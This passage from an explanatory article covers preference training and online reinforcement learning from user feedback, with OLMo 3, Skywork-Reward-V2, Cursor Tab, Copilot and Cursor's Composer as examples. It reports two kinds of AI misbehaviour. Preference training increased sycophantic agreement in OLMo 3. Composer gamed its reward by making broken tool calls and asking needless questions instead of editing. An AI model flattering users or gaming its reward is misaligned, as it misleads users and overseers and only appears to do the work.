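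The same paper proposes a cheaper method with no judge. A small model writes the preferred answer and an even smaller one writes the rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model usually does better. *Olmo 3* (2025) adopted this idea and lists 40,701 prompts from WildChat in its preference training. It found that copying more answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, made the OLMo model worse. Pairing those answers with much weaker ones helped, because preference training depends on the difference between two answers. WildChat's users therefore influenced which prompts OLMo 3 trained on, but their opinions of the answers were not used.

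Preference training can evidently make a model more sycophantic even when it doesn't reward users' approval, which OpenAI suspected as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after preference training. Most of the 260,000 training pairs came in equal numbers from the method without a judge and from a GPT judge. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the unjudged pairs alone. Perhaps the stronger model in the method without a judge flattered people more than the weaker one did, and OLMo 3 learned to do the same.

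Language models' preferences may also differ from users'. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write answers that would attract more or less engagement, and compared these with 1.17 million answers on the forums Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. To attract more engagement, the models added evidence and step-by-step explanations, but votes on the forums were more closely linked to emotion and memorable wording. This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because forum readers may vote for an entertaining answer over a correct one. But if a developer replaces users with a judge model, it may not choose the answers users would.

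Skywork-Reward-V2 uses human labels to find where its reward model is weak, then adds machine-labelled training data there. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. The first stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. People carefully labelled a small set, and language models labelled the rest. The researchers trained the reward model on the machine labels and tested it against the human ones. For each pair it got wrong, the system found up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label next. The system found four if the reward model chose the right answer with 60% probability, and one if the probability was 90%.

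In the second stage, reward models from the first stage filtered tens of millions of pairs without further human labels. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. But a mistake that the human labellers share, such as favouring confident answers, could spread to millions of pairs that nobody checks.

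Coding tools, by contrast, have moved towards user feedback. Programmers accept a suggestion from Cursor's Tab by pressing a key, and Cursor handles more than 400 million requests a day, so it gets far more feedback than a chatbot that relies on hearts. Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that after training on these decisions, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from showing them fewer bad ones.

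The choice of rewards can teach a model when to hold back. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model then does better by showing nothing unless the chance is above 25%, the threshold given in Plushcap's summary of Jain's post. Meta had no equivalent with hearts, because a missing heart could have many explanations.

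Programmers can accept code before they know whether it works, so some companies also measure what happens later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for the Copilot assistant, and 20% more characters that programmers both accepted and kept. For another Copilot feature, which suggests edits, GitHub uses a large reasoning model as a judge in training and regularly revises the grading criteria. This lets the company train on code samples without labelled suggestions.

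Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes using users' reactions to train Composer, an agent that edits code over many steps. Cursor can collect reactions, retrain the model and release it in about five hours. In a live test, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But according to daily.dev's summary, the agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing. Asking questions helped because a question couldn't count as a bad edit. Meta's chatbot had instead learned to ask too few questions, because hearts came at the end of a conversation.
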